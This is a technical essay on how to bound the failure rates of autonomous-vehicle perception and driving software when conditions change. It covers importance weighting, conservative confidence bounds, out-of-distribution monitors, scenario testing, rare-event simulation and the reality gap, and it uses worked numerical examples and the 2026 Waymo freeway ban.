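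On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department gained the power to impose such targeted limits when its rules changed earlier in the year. Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and it paused its freeway service in other states too.

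The crash statistics leave out the freeways where this gap occurred, and including them would not have revealed it, because the cars didn't crash. A fleet could enter every closure of a certain type and still have an excellent average, just as the invented detector could miss everyone lying in the road and still meet its target. To find the gap, an assessor needs a separate entry for construction closures, showing how often the cars met one and how often they drove in.

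Press reports give only the number of entries, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. The three cars on Route 101 shouldn't count as three independent failures, because they met the same closure. The reports also don't establish whether perception, the map or the planner was at fault in November. But *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the department as saying the Route 101 incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". The months of freeway driving since July had therefore not shown that the earlier repair worked in every kind of closure.

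Before its cars can return, Waymo has to provide evidence that they safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. To show with 95% confidence that the cars enter at most one closure in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 independent closures with no entries, in the same mix as on the road. Miles on open freeway would not count towards that number.

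## Carrying the claim over to changed conditions

A test result applies to one version of the detector and one mix of conditions, and both will change after release. The company may start a service in a second city, a foggy autumn may follow a clear one, and engineers will retrain the network or switch to another camera. Before deciding what to test again, the company must determine which parts of its claim the change has weakened.

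### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Invented example | What fails | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of known situations | More fog than in profile P3 | The profile, and with it the overall miss rate | The miss rate within each situation |
| The kinds of input | Carnival costumes that hide the whole body | The profile, and perhaps the assumptions of the safety contract | The miss rates for situations in the tests |
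| The relation between input and correct answer | A heavier car needs more room to brake | The definition of a miss, and with it the count | The recordings, which the company can score again |
| The sensors or software | A wider lens, or release 4.3 | The release and hardware named in the claim | Indirect evidence from the old version |

In statistics, covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs, and concept shift is a change in the relation between an input and its correct answer. Concept shift is easy to overlook because the images and the network's outputs can stay the same. For example, if the stopping distance increases, a late detection that used to be acceptable can become a miss. The company can then correct its count of misses without driving again, but only if it logged the distance of every detection.

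One decision, such as expanding to a second city, can cause several of these changes at once. The new city may have more fog, unfamiliar street furniture and a different model of car.

### Reweighting the old tests

Suppose the invented detector misses 0.5 pedestrians per 10,000 encounters in clear weather and 50 per 10,000 in fog. If fog makes up 1% of encounters, the overall rate is

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 50 = 0.995 per 10,000,

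and the claim just holds. If fog makes up 10%, the rate is 5.45 per 10,000, more than five times the limit, although the network has not changed.

The company can calculate the new rate from the old tests. Let p(x) be the old share of situation x, q(x) its new share and m(x) the miss rate there. The new overall rate is

sum of q(x) × m(x) = sum of p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × m(x).

The right side is an average over the old profile in which each encounter counts q(x) / p(x) times. This is importance weighting. Here a foggy encounter gets a weight of 0.10 / 0.01 = 10, and a clear one gets 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91. If the old test had 60,000 encounters, with three misses in fog and three in clear weather, the unweighted rate is 1 per 10,000 and the weighted rate is

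(3 × 10 + 3 × 0.91) / 60,000 ≈ 5.5 per 10,000.

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because a few encounters then dominate it. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 0.01 × 10² + 0.99 × 0.91² ≈ 1.82, so the effective sample size is 1 / 1.82 ≈ 55% of the data.

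Even 55% is too high for this detector. The formula assumes that outcomes vary about equally at every weight, but after weighting, most of the misses come from fog, which accounts for only 600 of the 60,000 encounters. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 2.9 per 10,000. A new test with 10% fog would reach the same precision with about 6,500 encounters, or 11% of the original number.

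Importance weighting also requires the miss rate within each situation to stay the same. If fog is denser in the second city, the foggy encounters from the first city don't represent it, even when multiplied by ten.

The method fails completely when the old tests contain no fog, because the weight for foggy encounters would be 0.10 divided by zero and there are no such encounters to apply it to. A program that weights the available data gives every clear encounter the same weight, estimates 0.5 misses per 10,000 and reports an effective sample size of 100%. But the detector might miss anywhere from none to all of the people it encounters in fog, so the new rate could be anything from 0.45 to about 1,000 per 10,000.

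### Worst-case bounds

If the company doesn't know the miss rate in each situation, it can still limit the rise in the overall miss rate by limiting how much the profile changes. One measure of change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two profiles assign to the same set of situations. For the two fog profiles it is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. The miss rate can't rise by more than this distance, so the new rate is at most about 0.0901, or 901 misses per 10,000, which is too loose a bound to be useful. To guarantee a rise of no more than 0.1 misses per 10,000, the distance would have to be at most one in 100,000.

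Capping the density ratio q(x) / p(x) works better because it multiplies the old rate instead of adding to it. If no situation becomes more than ten times as common, the new miss rate is at most ten times the old one. Here that bound is 9.95 per 10,000, just under 10⁻³, and the true rate is 5.45 per 10,000. The bound would equal the true rate if every miss happened in fog. But someone has to justify the cap for every situation, including those missing from the company's list, and the ratio is infinite for a situation that never occurred under the old profile.

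Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derive a similar rule for tests without failures. They had nuclear reactor protection systems in mind, where the mix of emergencies in use may differ from the mix in testing. If situation i has nᵢ tests and a miss rate of mᵢ, the probability of a clean test is at most e raised to minus the sum of nᵢ × mᵢ. At 95% confidence, a clean result therefore limits this sum to 3.00. The highest overall rate within that limit puts all the misses in the situation with the most use per test, so the bound is

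3.00 × (largest value of qᵢ / nᵢ).

The invented company's test had no misses in 29,960 encounters, about 300 of them in fog. If fog rises to 10% of encounters, the bound becomes 3.00 × 0.10 / 300 = 10⁻³, ten times the claim. Bishop and Povyakalo interpret this as a loss of relevant tests. Only 2,996 encounters still count, made up of the 300 in fog and enough clear ones to match the new mix.

The company can address this by testing more in the situations that might become common. With about 2,700 extra foggy encounters and no misses, it could claim one miss in 10,000 for any share of fog from 1% to 10%, and its test would grow by only 9%. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 200 in fog would almost certainly fail this test, because it would miss 15 on average.

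Bishop and Povyakalo's own example has 3,000 tests in five classes, with six tests in the rarest class. If that class's share of use rises by ten percentage points, the bound rises from 10⁻³ to 4 × 10⁻². Adding 300 tests to the rarest class limits the worst increase to a factor of about 2.3, whichever class gains the ten points. Adding 300 tests to every class preserves the original bound. Reactor testers can simulate a rare emergency whenever they like, but the company would need 135,000 hours of ordinary driving to collect 2,700 foggy encounters if 1% of encounters are foggy. It will have to drive where fog is common and then show that the fog there is comparable.

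### Guarantees that adjust the detector

Conformal risk control, a statistical method, changes the detector instead of the claim. A detector reports an object only if the object's score exceeds a threshold, and lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. The method uses labelled images to choose a threshold that keeps the expected share of missed objects within a set limit. Its guarantee requires that new images be exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that swapping them would not change any probabilities, and fog that lasts all morning breaks this condition.

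In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set a threshold on clear days to miss no more than 20% of objects. At night, it missed between 28% and 36%. Separate thresholds for each condition brought the miss rate back to 20%, but at night they produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, and a car could hardly drive with that many. Using separate thresholds also requires the car to identify the current condition, and the weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues built from camera images alone failed to isolate fog.

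Their budget is 2,000 times as large as the invented target. The method adds 1 / (n + 1) to the measured loss as a safety margin, so a budget of one in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 labelled images per condition, even if the detector misses nothing. Even then, the method limits only the expected miss rate and doesn't provide the 95% confidence that the company's claim includes. If the network never assigns a pedestrian a score, no threshold can detect that person. For arbitrary shifts, Taylor and colleagues note that the guarantee loosens in proportion to the total variation distance, so the guarantee is useless here for the same reason as before.

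### Moving to a new city or version

An assessor often has no detailed comparison of the profiles, only a judgement that the second city is calmer or that the new release fixes known faults. Zhao and colleagues extended CBI to use such judgements. Call the old city or version A and the new one B. The assessor states the prior confidence θ that A meets its engineering goal, and the probability φ that B's failure rate is no higher than A's. If φ is greater than 1 − θ, the worst-case prior consists of three possibilities:

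- A and B both exactly meet the goal, with probability φ + θ − 1;
- A and B both fall just short of the claimed bound, with probability 1 − θ;
- A is almost perfect and B falls just short of the bound, with probability 1 − φ.

If φ is 1 − θ or less, the worst-case confidence in B is zero, however long the tests.

Driving without failures in A makes it less likely that the function falls short in both A and B, because a function that was bad in A would probably have failed there. But a function that is near-perfect in A and worse in B would also have no failures in A, so only driving in B can rule out that possibility.

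The table starts where A has just reached 95% confidence. For deaths per mile, this takes 69 million clean miles with 90% prior confidence. For the invented detector, it takes 17,300 clean encounters with 80% prior confidence.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Miles without a death needed in B | Encounters without a miss needed in B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | none |
| 99% | 19 million | 2,900 |
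| 95% | 73 million | 10,400 |
| 80% | 177 million | 24,100 |

Zhao and colleagues put the 80% figure for deaths at around 170 million miles, while their formula gives 177 million.

This looks like a paradox. An assessor who ignored A and assessed B from scratch with 90% prior confidence would need 69 million miles. Knowing that A has a clean record and that B is probably no worse seems to add more than 100 million miles to that requirement.

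The two calculations start from different beliefs about B. Assessing B from scratch assumes 90% confidence that B itself meets the goal. The calculation with A doesn't assume this, and its stated beliefs guarantee only 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 70% confidence. Starting from 70% and with no driving in A, the assessor would need about 194 million miles in B. The clean record in A reduces that by only 17 million miles.

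An assessor who can also defend 90% confidence in B should include that confidence in the argument. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) analyses this case, and its formula reduces the 177 million miles to about 81 million. The figure remains above 69 million because the stated beliefs allow for B being good while A is terrible, a combination that A's clean record rules out.

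More driving in A eventually stops helping. If an assessor is 80% confident that B is no worse than A and has no separate belief about B, the requirement never falls below about 161 million miles, and it starts to rise again after roughly 350 million clean miles in A. A record that good suggests that A is nearly perfect, but the stated beliefs still allow B to be far worse. An assessor who finds this implausible has to add the reason as another belief.

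### What could justify "no worse"

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako and colleagues suggest that this may be too strict, since small changes rarely reduce reliability drastically. They list several grounds for believing that reliability is no worse after a change: engineers fixed known defects, they added an independent safety monitor, or the earlier tests were deliberately harder than the later use. The remaining doubt should reflect how often similar changes have reduced reliability.

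For a learned function, some of these grounds are much stronger than others. A monitor that can only add braking leaves the detector unchanged. Retraining can change every parameter in the network, so fixing the misses in one street may cause new ones elsewhere. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes in architecture or functionality can shift a system's behaviour enough to make earlier evidence unrepresentative. A company probably could not defend 99% confidence in a retrained detector without comparing it with the previous release on many encounters.

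A change of season with the same software is an easier case. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that drives through winter and into summer. The share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%, and they take this to support 90% confidence that summer is no worse. They also assume 80% prior confidence in the goal for each season. By their calculation, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

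Some of their numbers look too high. They report about 90% confidence after 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, but the formula that Salako and colleagues proved for the same beliefs gives 85%. By that formula, the 1,000 old winter scenarios count for as much as about 160 summer ones, a loss of more than four-fifths even in this favourable case, so the practical conclusion is similar.

### How much performance changes in practice

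Recent measurements give little reason to assume that a learned function will perform as well when conditions change. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images and tested them in other conditions. The table's middle column gives the loss in average precision over four types of object, as a range across the five detectors. The last column gives YOLO11m's recall for people. YOLO11m had the highest average precision in clear weather.

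| Condition | Loss in average precision | People found by YOLO11m |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | – | 55% |
| Fog | 0–3% | 45% |
| Snow | 16–24% | 47% |
| Rain | 19–35% | 42% |
| Night | 50–63% | 36% |

Fog barely lowers average precision, but YOLO11m found noticeably fewer people in it. The average gives cars, buses, trucks and people equal weight, and the fog images contain only 23 buses. All five detectors scored at least as well on those buses as they did on buses in clear weather. A company that monitored only the average would miss the drop in pedestrian detection.

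Mahin and colleagues took their clear images from one dataset and their bad-weather images from another, so places, cameras and labelling may have changed too, yet they attribute the losses solely to the environment. Vassilev and colleagues could vary the conditions separately because they worked mainly in simulation. They found that poor light, including fog and a low sun, hurt recognition most, and that the effect grew with distance.

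Driving models can also perform worse in new places. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, they lost between 3.4 and 6.1 points out of 100 when neither the test scenes nor the surrounding streets had appeared in training. A baseline without sensors lost 1.5. For the model with the largest loss, the share of scenes that scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, while its average on the remaining scenes fell by 1.4 points. With Pittsburgh removed from the training data, two models lost about 11 points there and less than one point in other cities. Löwens and colleagues had found no such drop in a similar experiment, but they used partly re-rendered scenes and a different model.

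In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a driving model trained only on data from Boston planned paths for three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Letting the model adapt during the drive removed between 8% and 46% of the increase. But adaptation complicates the safety case, because a function that changes its parameters on the road is no longer the version the company tested.

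A change of cameras can reduce a detector's performance more than a change of city. Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, rendered identical simulated scenes through 14 camera arrangements. Three of their four detectors failed almost completely when the field of view differed enough from the one in training. Training on a mixture of six arrangements still left losses of 38% to 71% on three new ones. These were compact models with low scores even on familiar cameras, so the percentages may not apply to a production system. But Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, also report significant losses when a detector is moved to another vehicle's cameras. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes severe losses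 for lidar.

Bader and colleagues also calculate a distance between camera arrangements from the cameras' positions, directions and fields of view. For three of the four detectors, this distance ranked unseen pairs of arrangements by difficulty fairly well, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. The company could use such a ranking to decide which car model to test first, but not to calculate a miss rate, since even the predicted loss in average precision was unstable.

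### Monitors for unfamiliar input

A company can also equip the car to detect changed conditions. An input monitor, often called an out-of-distribution detector, compares each image with the training images and raises an alarm when they differ too much. The car can then slow down, stop or signal for help. Monitoring matters most for new kinds of input, because weighting old tests differently can't account for them.

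The pedestrian detector's own confidence scores are a poor substitute, since missed pedestrians produce no score. Mahin and colleagues found that YOLO11m's scores were slightly better calibrated at night than by day, although it detected far fewer people at night.

Researchers usually rate input monitors by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher alarm score than a random familiar one. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) uses it to measure how well a monitor separates normal from bad weather in three real datasets. But AUROC doesn't give the monitor's error rates at a particular alarm threshold. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 1% catches only half of the unfamiliar images. At ten familiar images per second, it would also raise a false alarm every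 ten seconds on average.

Suppose the invented company's monitor flags 90% of foggy encounters and 1% of clear ones, and the car handles every flagged encounter safely. At 10% fog, the rate of misses without an alarm is

0.9 × 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 50 ≈ 0.95 per 10,000,

and the combined system meets the limit again. This assumes that the detector misses as many people in flagged fog as in unflagged fog. If 30% of its fog misses happen in encounters that the monitor doesn't flag, the rate is 1.95 and the claim fails.

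The company therefore has to measure what share of the misses the monitor flags, which may differ from the share of fog it flags. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor flags at least 90% of misses in fog, the company needs 29 such misses, all with an alarm. At one miss per 200 foggy encounters, that takes about 5,800 encounters. The same test has to show that the car's response is safe, because stopping on a fast road is also dangerous.

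Another reason the monitor needs its own confidence argument is that it is usually a learned function too, and changed conditions can degrade it. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, explain that a safety predictor with fixed parameters often loses its calibration and raises more false positives when its inputs shift. They adapt the predictor during operation, which worked in two simulated tasks and on small physical race cars. As with the driving model in Singapore, the adapted version then differs from the one the developers tested.

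Disagreement among several detectors can also serve as an alarm. Vassilev and colleagues run five models and use the spread of their scores as a proxy for uncertainty. Their procedure sets any score below 0.20 to zero, so when all five models miss an object, the spread is zero, the same as in perfect agreement. Training all five models on the same image collection makes shared misses more likely.

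### When to reopen the claim

The company should decide before release which events will reopen the claim. The clearest are changes to something the claim names. Retraining, a new image filter, a different lens or a move to another city ends the claim for release 4.2, even if every test result so far has been good. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also list changes in traffic patterns and seasonal changes in weather and light, which can happen without any decision by the company. For these, the company has to set limits and measure:

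- **Shares of situations.** With the miss rates in the fog example, the claim fails once fog exceeds 1.01% of encounters. A limit that close to the expected 1% gives no warning, so the company needs extra foggy tests before release to create a margin.
- **Encounters per hour.** If a new bus stop or route brings more than the assumed two encounters per hour, the target becomes stricter.
- **Alarms from the input monitor.** A rise in the alarm rate may mean new conditions or a fault in the monitor, and the company has to find out which.
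- **New kinds of road user.** One encounter with a vehicle or costume outside the list of situations is enough to require a review of the list.
- **Misses in use.** A detector exactly at the limit averages ten misses in 100,000 encounters, and has 16 or more less than 5% of the time.

The limit on misses works only if the company can find them, since a car cannot flag a pedestrian it failed to detect. Collisions and lidar recordings will reveal some misses, and people have to search a random sample of drives for the rest. If the company checks the count every week, it also needs a sequential rule, or chance alone will eventually trigger a review.

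The company also has to choose the period over which it measures each share. Profile P3 covers all seasons, so 10% fog in November can be consistent with 1% over the year. The annual claim would still hold, but people who met the car that November would have faced a miss rate of 5.45 per 10,000. *CUBICS* proposes updating the estimates during operation, dividing each observation among the possible situations when the car is unsure which one it is in. These updates can show that a limit was crossed in one month, before the annual average changes enough for the claim to need review.

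## Using scenario tests and simulation as evidence

Rare situations take too long to collect in ordinary driving, and some are too dangerous to wait for. Developers therefore choose hard scenarios and stage them on a test track or in a simulator. A scenario describes how a traffic situation develops over a few seconds, such as a child running out from behind a parked van as the car approaches at 40 km/h.

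### Why a pass rate is not a failure rate

The share of scenarios that a system fails depends heavily on how the testers chose them. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a self-driving truck in a simulator. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the testers added errors to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. A search program that had learned to find harmful errors caused collisions in 94.6% of its 300 runs, and another that favoured more likely errors caused them in 3.1% of its runs.

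All three tests used the same planner. None of the results is a collision rate for the road, because the tests covered only one manoeuvre and Warner and colleagues set the perception errors to the maximum allowed instead of measuring those of a real system. Even under the test conditions, 2,000 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of about one in 670 runs.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving software Autoware in 14 kinds of simulated scenario, of which it passed six. It hit the pedestrian in 79% of the tests where someone crossed away from a crosswalk and in none where someone crossed at one. The testers left out trivial cases and sampled risky ones more densely, so these percentages show where the software is weak but not how often it would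 hit pedestrians in ordinary driving.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose enough test cases for what they call 95% confidence. They explain that this confidence, which is neither classical nor Bayesian, rests on the assumption that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. For a learned function, that assumption needs its own evidence.

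### Scenario tests and mileage tests

Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare scenario-based testing with two older software testing methods. Partition testing divides the possible inputs into groups and tests some from each. Scenario-based testing is a form of partition testing, because engineers divide the ODD into kinds of scenario and pick examples of each. Random testing draws inputs as often as they occur in use. Mileage testing is random testing, because vehicles on the road meet scenarios at their natural frequency.

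Zhao and colleagues propose using both mileage tests and scenario tests to estimate one measure, the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from the operational profile. Mileage tests estimate it directly. Scenario tests can also estimate it if the testers know how common each kind of scenario is, and either sample within each kind in natural proportions or correct for having chosen harder examples. Unlike a coverage target, this measure also provides a stopping rule, since testing can end when the remaining risk is acceptable.

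Scenario tests are supposed to be better at finding faults, but whether they are depends on where the faults lie. In the simplest model in the paper, the system has one fault, which causes a failure in a share q of random scenarios. If testers find the fault, engineers remove it. The expected failure rate after testing and repair is therefore q times the probability that the tests miss the fault.

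Suppose the invented company can run 2,000 tests. It can draw them all at random from the ODD, or divide the ODD into 20 kinds of scenario and run 100 tests of each. The table compares the two plans for two possible faults, each confined to one kind of scenario.

| | Fault in a rare kind | Fault in a common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters of this kind | 0.1% | 50% |
| Misses within this kind | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
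| Misses per 10,000 encounters overall | 1 | 5 |
| Chance that random tests overlook the fault | 82% | 37% |
| Chance that scenario tests overlook it | 0.003% | 90% |
| Expected misses per 10,000 after random tests | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Expected misses per 10,000 after scenario tests | almost 0 | 4.5 |

With equal numbers of tests for each kind of scenario, scenario testing is better than random testing only when the kind that contains the fault makes up less than one-twentieth of use. A scenario search may therefore find dozens of the 5,000-year faults mentioned earlier and miss the one fault that matters. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better. Their model assumes that a repair adds no new faults, which is hard to defend when the repair means retraining a network.

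There is also a practical reason to test ordinary driving. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test programme made up only of extreme cases would miss most of what led to those crashes. The finding doesn't show that unusual conditions are safe, since cars spend little time in them.

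### Estimating a rare failure rate in simulation

Rare-event simulation combines the speed of chosen tests with an estimate of the failure rate. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) shows that plain random simulation is slow because it needs about 1 / (p × e²) runs to estimate a probability p with a relative error of e. Estimating a failure rate of one in 10,000 this way, with a relative error of 10%, takes about a million runs.

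Importance sampling reduces this number with the same kind of weights used for a change in the share of fog. Suppose that in the invented company's simulated traffic, a child runs out from behind a van in one in 1,000 encounters, and the detector misses one in 20 of these children.

1. **Sample the dangerous situation more often.** The company runs 10,000 encounters, half of them with a running child.
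2. **Weight each result back.** A running child gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and any other encounter gets 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998. If the detector misses 250 children and nobody else, the estimate is 250 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.5 misses per 10,000 encounters.
3. **Estimate the variance.** Each run contributes its weight if the detector missed the person and zero if it didn't. The variance of these contributions is 250 × 0.002² / 10,000 − (5 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 9.75 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing by 10,000 runs and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.03 per 10,000.

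Plain simulation would need about 5.1 million runs for the same precision, so the method is about 500 times faster here.

However, the small standard error can be badly wrong. Suppose the detector also misses one person in 20,000 in the other, ordinary encounters. The true rate is then one in 10,000. But there is a 78% chance that the 5,000 ordinary runs contain no such miss, in which case the company would report half the true rate with an apparent error of 6%. A single miss in those runs would raise the estimate from 0.5 to 2.5 per 10,000. The method is efficient only if the engineers already know roughly where the failures are.

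Subset simulation needs less of this knowledge. It splits a rare failure into a series of more common steps, such as coming within five metres of a pedestrian, then within two, then hitting the person. If there are four steps and each follows the previous one a tenth of the time, the probability of the last is 10⁻⁴, and a few thousand runs may be enough to estimate it. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners already use such techniques but find them hard to apply when a scenario has many variables.

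### From highway traffic to a simulated town

O'Kelly and colleagues applied importance sampling to a driving system that used deep learning for both perception and control. They trained simulated drivers to imitate vehicles in videos of highway traffic and then searched for the traffic most likely to bring the car close to a collision. This was 2 to 20 times faster than plain simulation. They noted that the estimated probability is meaningful only if the developer can estimate how real traffic behaves.

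*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) introduced the approach that Liu and colleagues now use. At each moment, a program identifies the surrounding vehicle most likely to cause a crash. It multiplies the natural probability of each possible manoeuvre by the estimated chance that it would lead to a collision. It then makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, while the others drive normally. The weight for a whole drive is the product of the ratios of natural to altered probability at each step.

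With this method, Liu and colleagues ran Autoware for about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town, which took 936 hours of computing on several servers. They estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers in Michigan. They say the method is orders of magnitude faster than plain simulation and does not bias the estimate.

Autoware is a poor test of the method's speed-up because it crashes so often. It would crash about once every 330 miles in plain simulation. A car as safe as a human driver would crash about once every 330,000 miles, and at that rate the method's precision matters far more.

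"Without bias" also means only that the weighted results match the crash rate in the simulated traffic. To check how realistic that traffic was, Liu and colleagues compared crash rates and found 2.93 crashes per million miles for simulated human drivers and 3.00 for real ones. The rates are close partly because the team had adjusted the simulated drivers' mistakes to match crash statistics. The comparison also doesn't show how people behave near an automated car. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* notes that they may drive differently around one, and that simulators may have to account for this.

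The result provides no evidence about the invented detector, because Liu and colleagues bypassed perception and gave Autoware the true positions of all objects. A car with the same planner and a poor pedestrian detector would have had the same estimated crash rate.

### How simulator error enters the bound

Testing the detector in simulation requires artificial camera images. The difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real-world run is called the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that a simulator that is more benign than reality creates false confidence. For example, if simulated rain never leaves drops on the lens, the detector may miss fewer people in simulation than on a real wet street.

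More runs don't close this gap. Zhao and colleagues divide the difference between a simulated and a road estimate into three parts: chance variation in the simulation, chance variation on the road, and the simulator's bias. More data reduce the first two, but only a better simulator reduces the bias. They propose a measure called risk estimation fidelity, which requires that

P(|simulated estimate − road estimate| < ε) > 1 − α,

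where ε is the tolerated difference and 1 − α the required confidence.

In one example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator passes if there is at least 95% confidence that the two underlying rates differ by less than two percentage points. Here the confidence is only 83%, so it fails. Doubling the simulated scenarios to 4,000, with 102 near misses, raises the confidence to 91%, which is still too low. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios and just passes.

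The car then completes 50,000 simulated scenarios with 1,415 near misses, which gives an interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for the near-miss rate in the simulator. To get an upper limit for the road, an assessor has to add the tolerated difference of two percentage points, which gives about 5%. The 500 road scenarios alone also give an upper limit of about 5%, so the simulated ones haven't improved it.

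Zhao and colleagues offer the example as a demonstration and acknowledge several limits. If failures are rare, a small road sample will usually contain none, and a simulator that wrongly shows none would match it. Similar failure rates on the road and in simulation can also come from different failures. The measure treats errors in both directions alike, although a hazard that the simulator misses is much worse than a simulated failure that never happens on the road. Zhao and colleagues expect a Bayesian version to draw on other evidence too, such as the quality of the simulator's physical models.

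They also suggest that an assessor could treat the simulator like the old city in the earlier analysis of changed conditions. Using the same numbers, if the invented company had 17,300 clean encounters in simulation and 95% confidence that the detector is no worse on the road than in simulation, it would still need to collect about 10,400 clean encounters on the road.

### Testing the same scenes twice

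Running the same encounters on a track and in simulation, then comparing the results encounter by encounter, is more informative than comparing the two overall miss rates. Suppose the detector misses ten of 1,000 encounters on the track and ten of their 1,000 simulated copies. The miss rates agree, but the track misses may all involve dark clothing while the simulated misses all involve a low sun. The simulator would then give the wrong miss rate for a winter evening.

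Paired results also show how the simulator's error enters the final bound. Every encounter missed on the road is either missed in simulation too or detected there, so

road miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + share missed on the road but detected in simulation.

If the invented company tests 10,000 pairs and finds no encounter of the last kind, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of such encounters is still 3.0 per 10,000, three times the whole allowance. Lowering the bound to 0.5 per 10,000 requires testing about 60,000 pairs, also without finding one. That is twice as many road encounters as the direct zero-miss test requires.

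Pairs are more useful for estimating an average. In the method of Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, the developer has n scenes with both a real and a simulated result, and k more scenes with only a simulated one. The estimate is

average real result − β × (average simulated result in the n scenes − average simulated result in the k scenes).

If the n paired scenes happened to be easier than the k others in simulation, the formula corrects the real average for this. The best choice of β reduces the variance by a factor of

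1 − ρ² × k / (k + n),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results.

Luo and colleagues tested a method that combines real and simulated results, using a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives with a neural network. They had 138 intersection scenes with both real and simulated results, and 781 more in simulation only. For the distance to the nearest vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the method reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Real driving alone would have needed 807 scenes for the same precision. In another test, with a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the method barely improved the precision. This failure is safe because a poor simulator still leaves the developer with roughly the precision of the real data.

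Simulated and real results can be highly correlated without being close in value. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) points out that the best simulator for another paired method is one with a constant error, even a large one. The developer can subtract a constant error, but not one that changes from scene to scene.

The saving would be much smaller for rare misses. If the detector misses people equally often in both settings and half of the misses coincide, the correlation is about 0.5, and the variance falls by at most 25%. The company would also need enough paired misses to estimate the correlation. Luo and colleagues say their method works only for averages and assumes randomly sampled scenes, whereas developers often collect interesting ones.

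Track tests need fewer runs to check a simulator in situations where failures are common. In the example with running children, the simulated miss rate is 5%. If the company stages 200 such encounters with a moving dummy and the detector misses ten, the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate is about 8.4%. Since running children make up one encounter in 1,000, they contribute at most 0.84 misses per 10,000 encounters. The company still has to justify the one-in-1,000 share and show that the dummy looks enough like a child to a camera.

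Liu and colleagues ran tests of this kind with a Tesla Model 3, which relied on its own sensors. The car stopped for a dummy child in all five cases. This shows that the procedure is practical, but even if the five cases had been chosen at random, the result would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

### Generated images and video

Generative models trained on many images or videos can produce scenes that nobody recorded. Developers can ask for a snowy version of a street or an added pedestrian. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark of driving in unfamiliar situations, and Liu and colleagues both point to such models, including Nvidia's Cosmos, as a way to make simulation more realistic.

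Realistic generated images aren't enough to support an estimate of a detector's miss rate. A generative model trained on few examples of people lying in the road may render them badly or make them look like standing people turned on their side. If the detector was trained on the same recordings, both may lack the same cases. Labels can also be wrong, since a model prompted for a child behind a van may generate only the van. Importance sampling requires each scene's probability in real driving, which a generated video doesn't provide.

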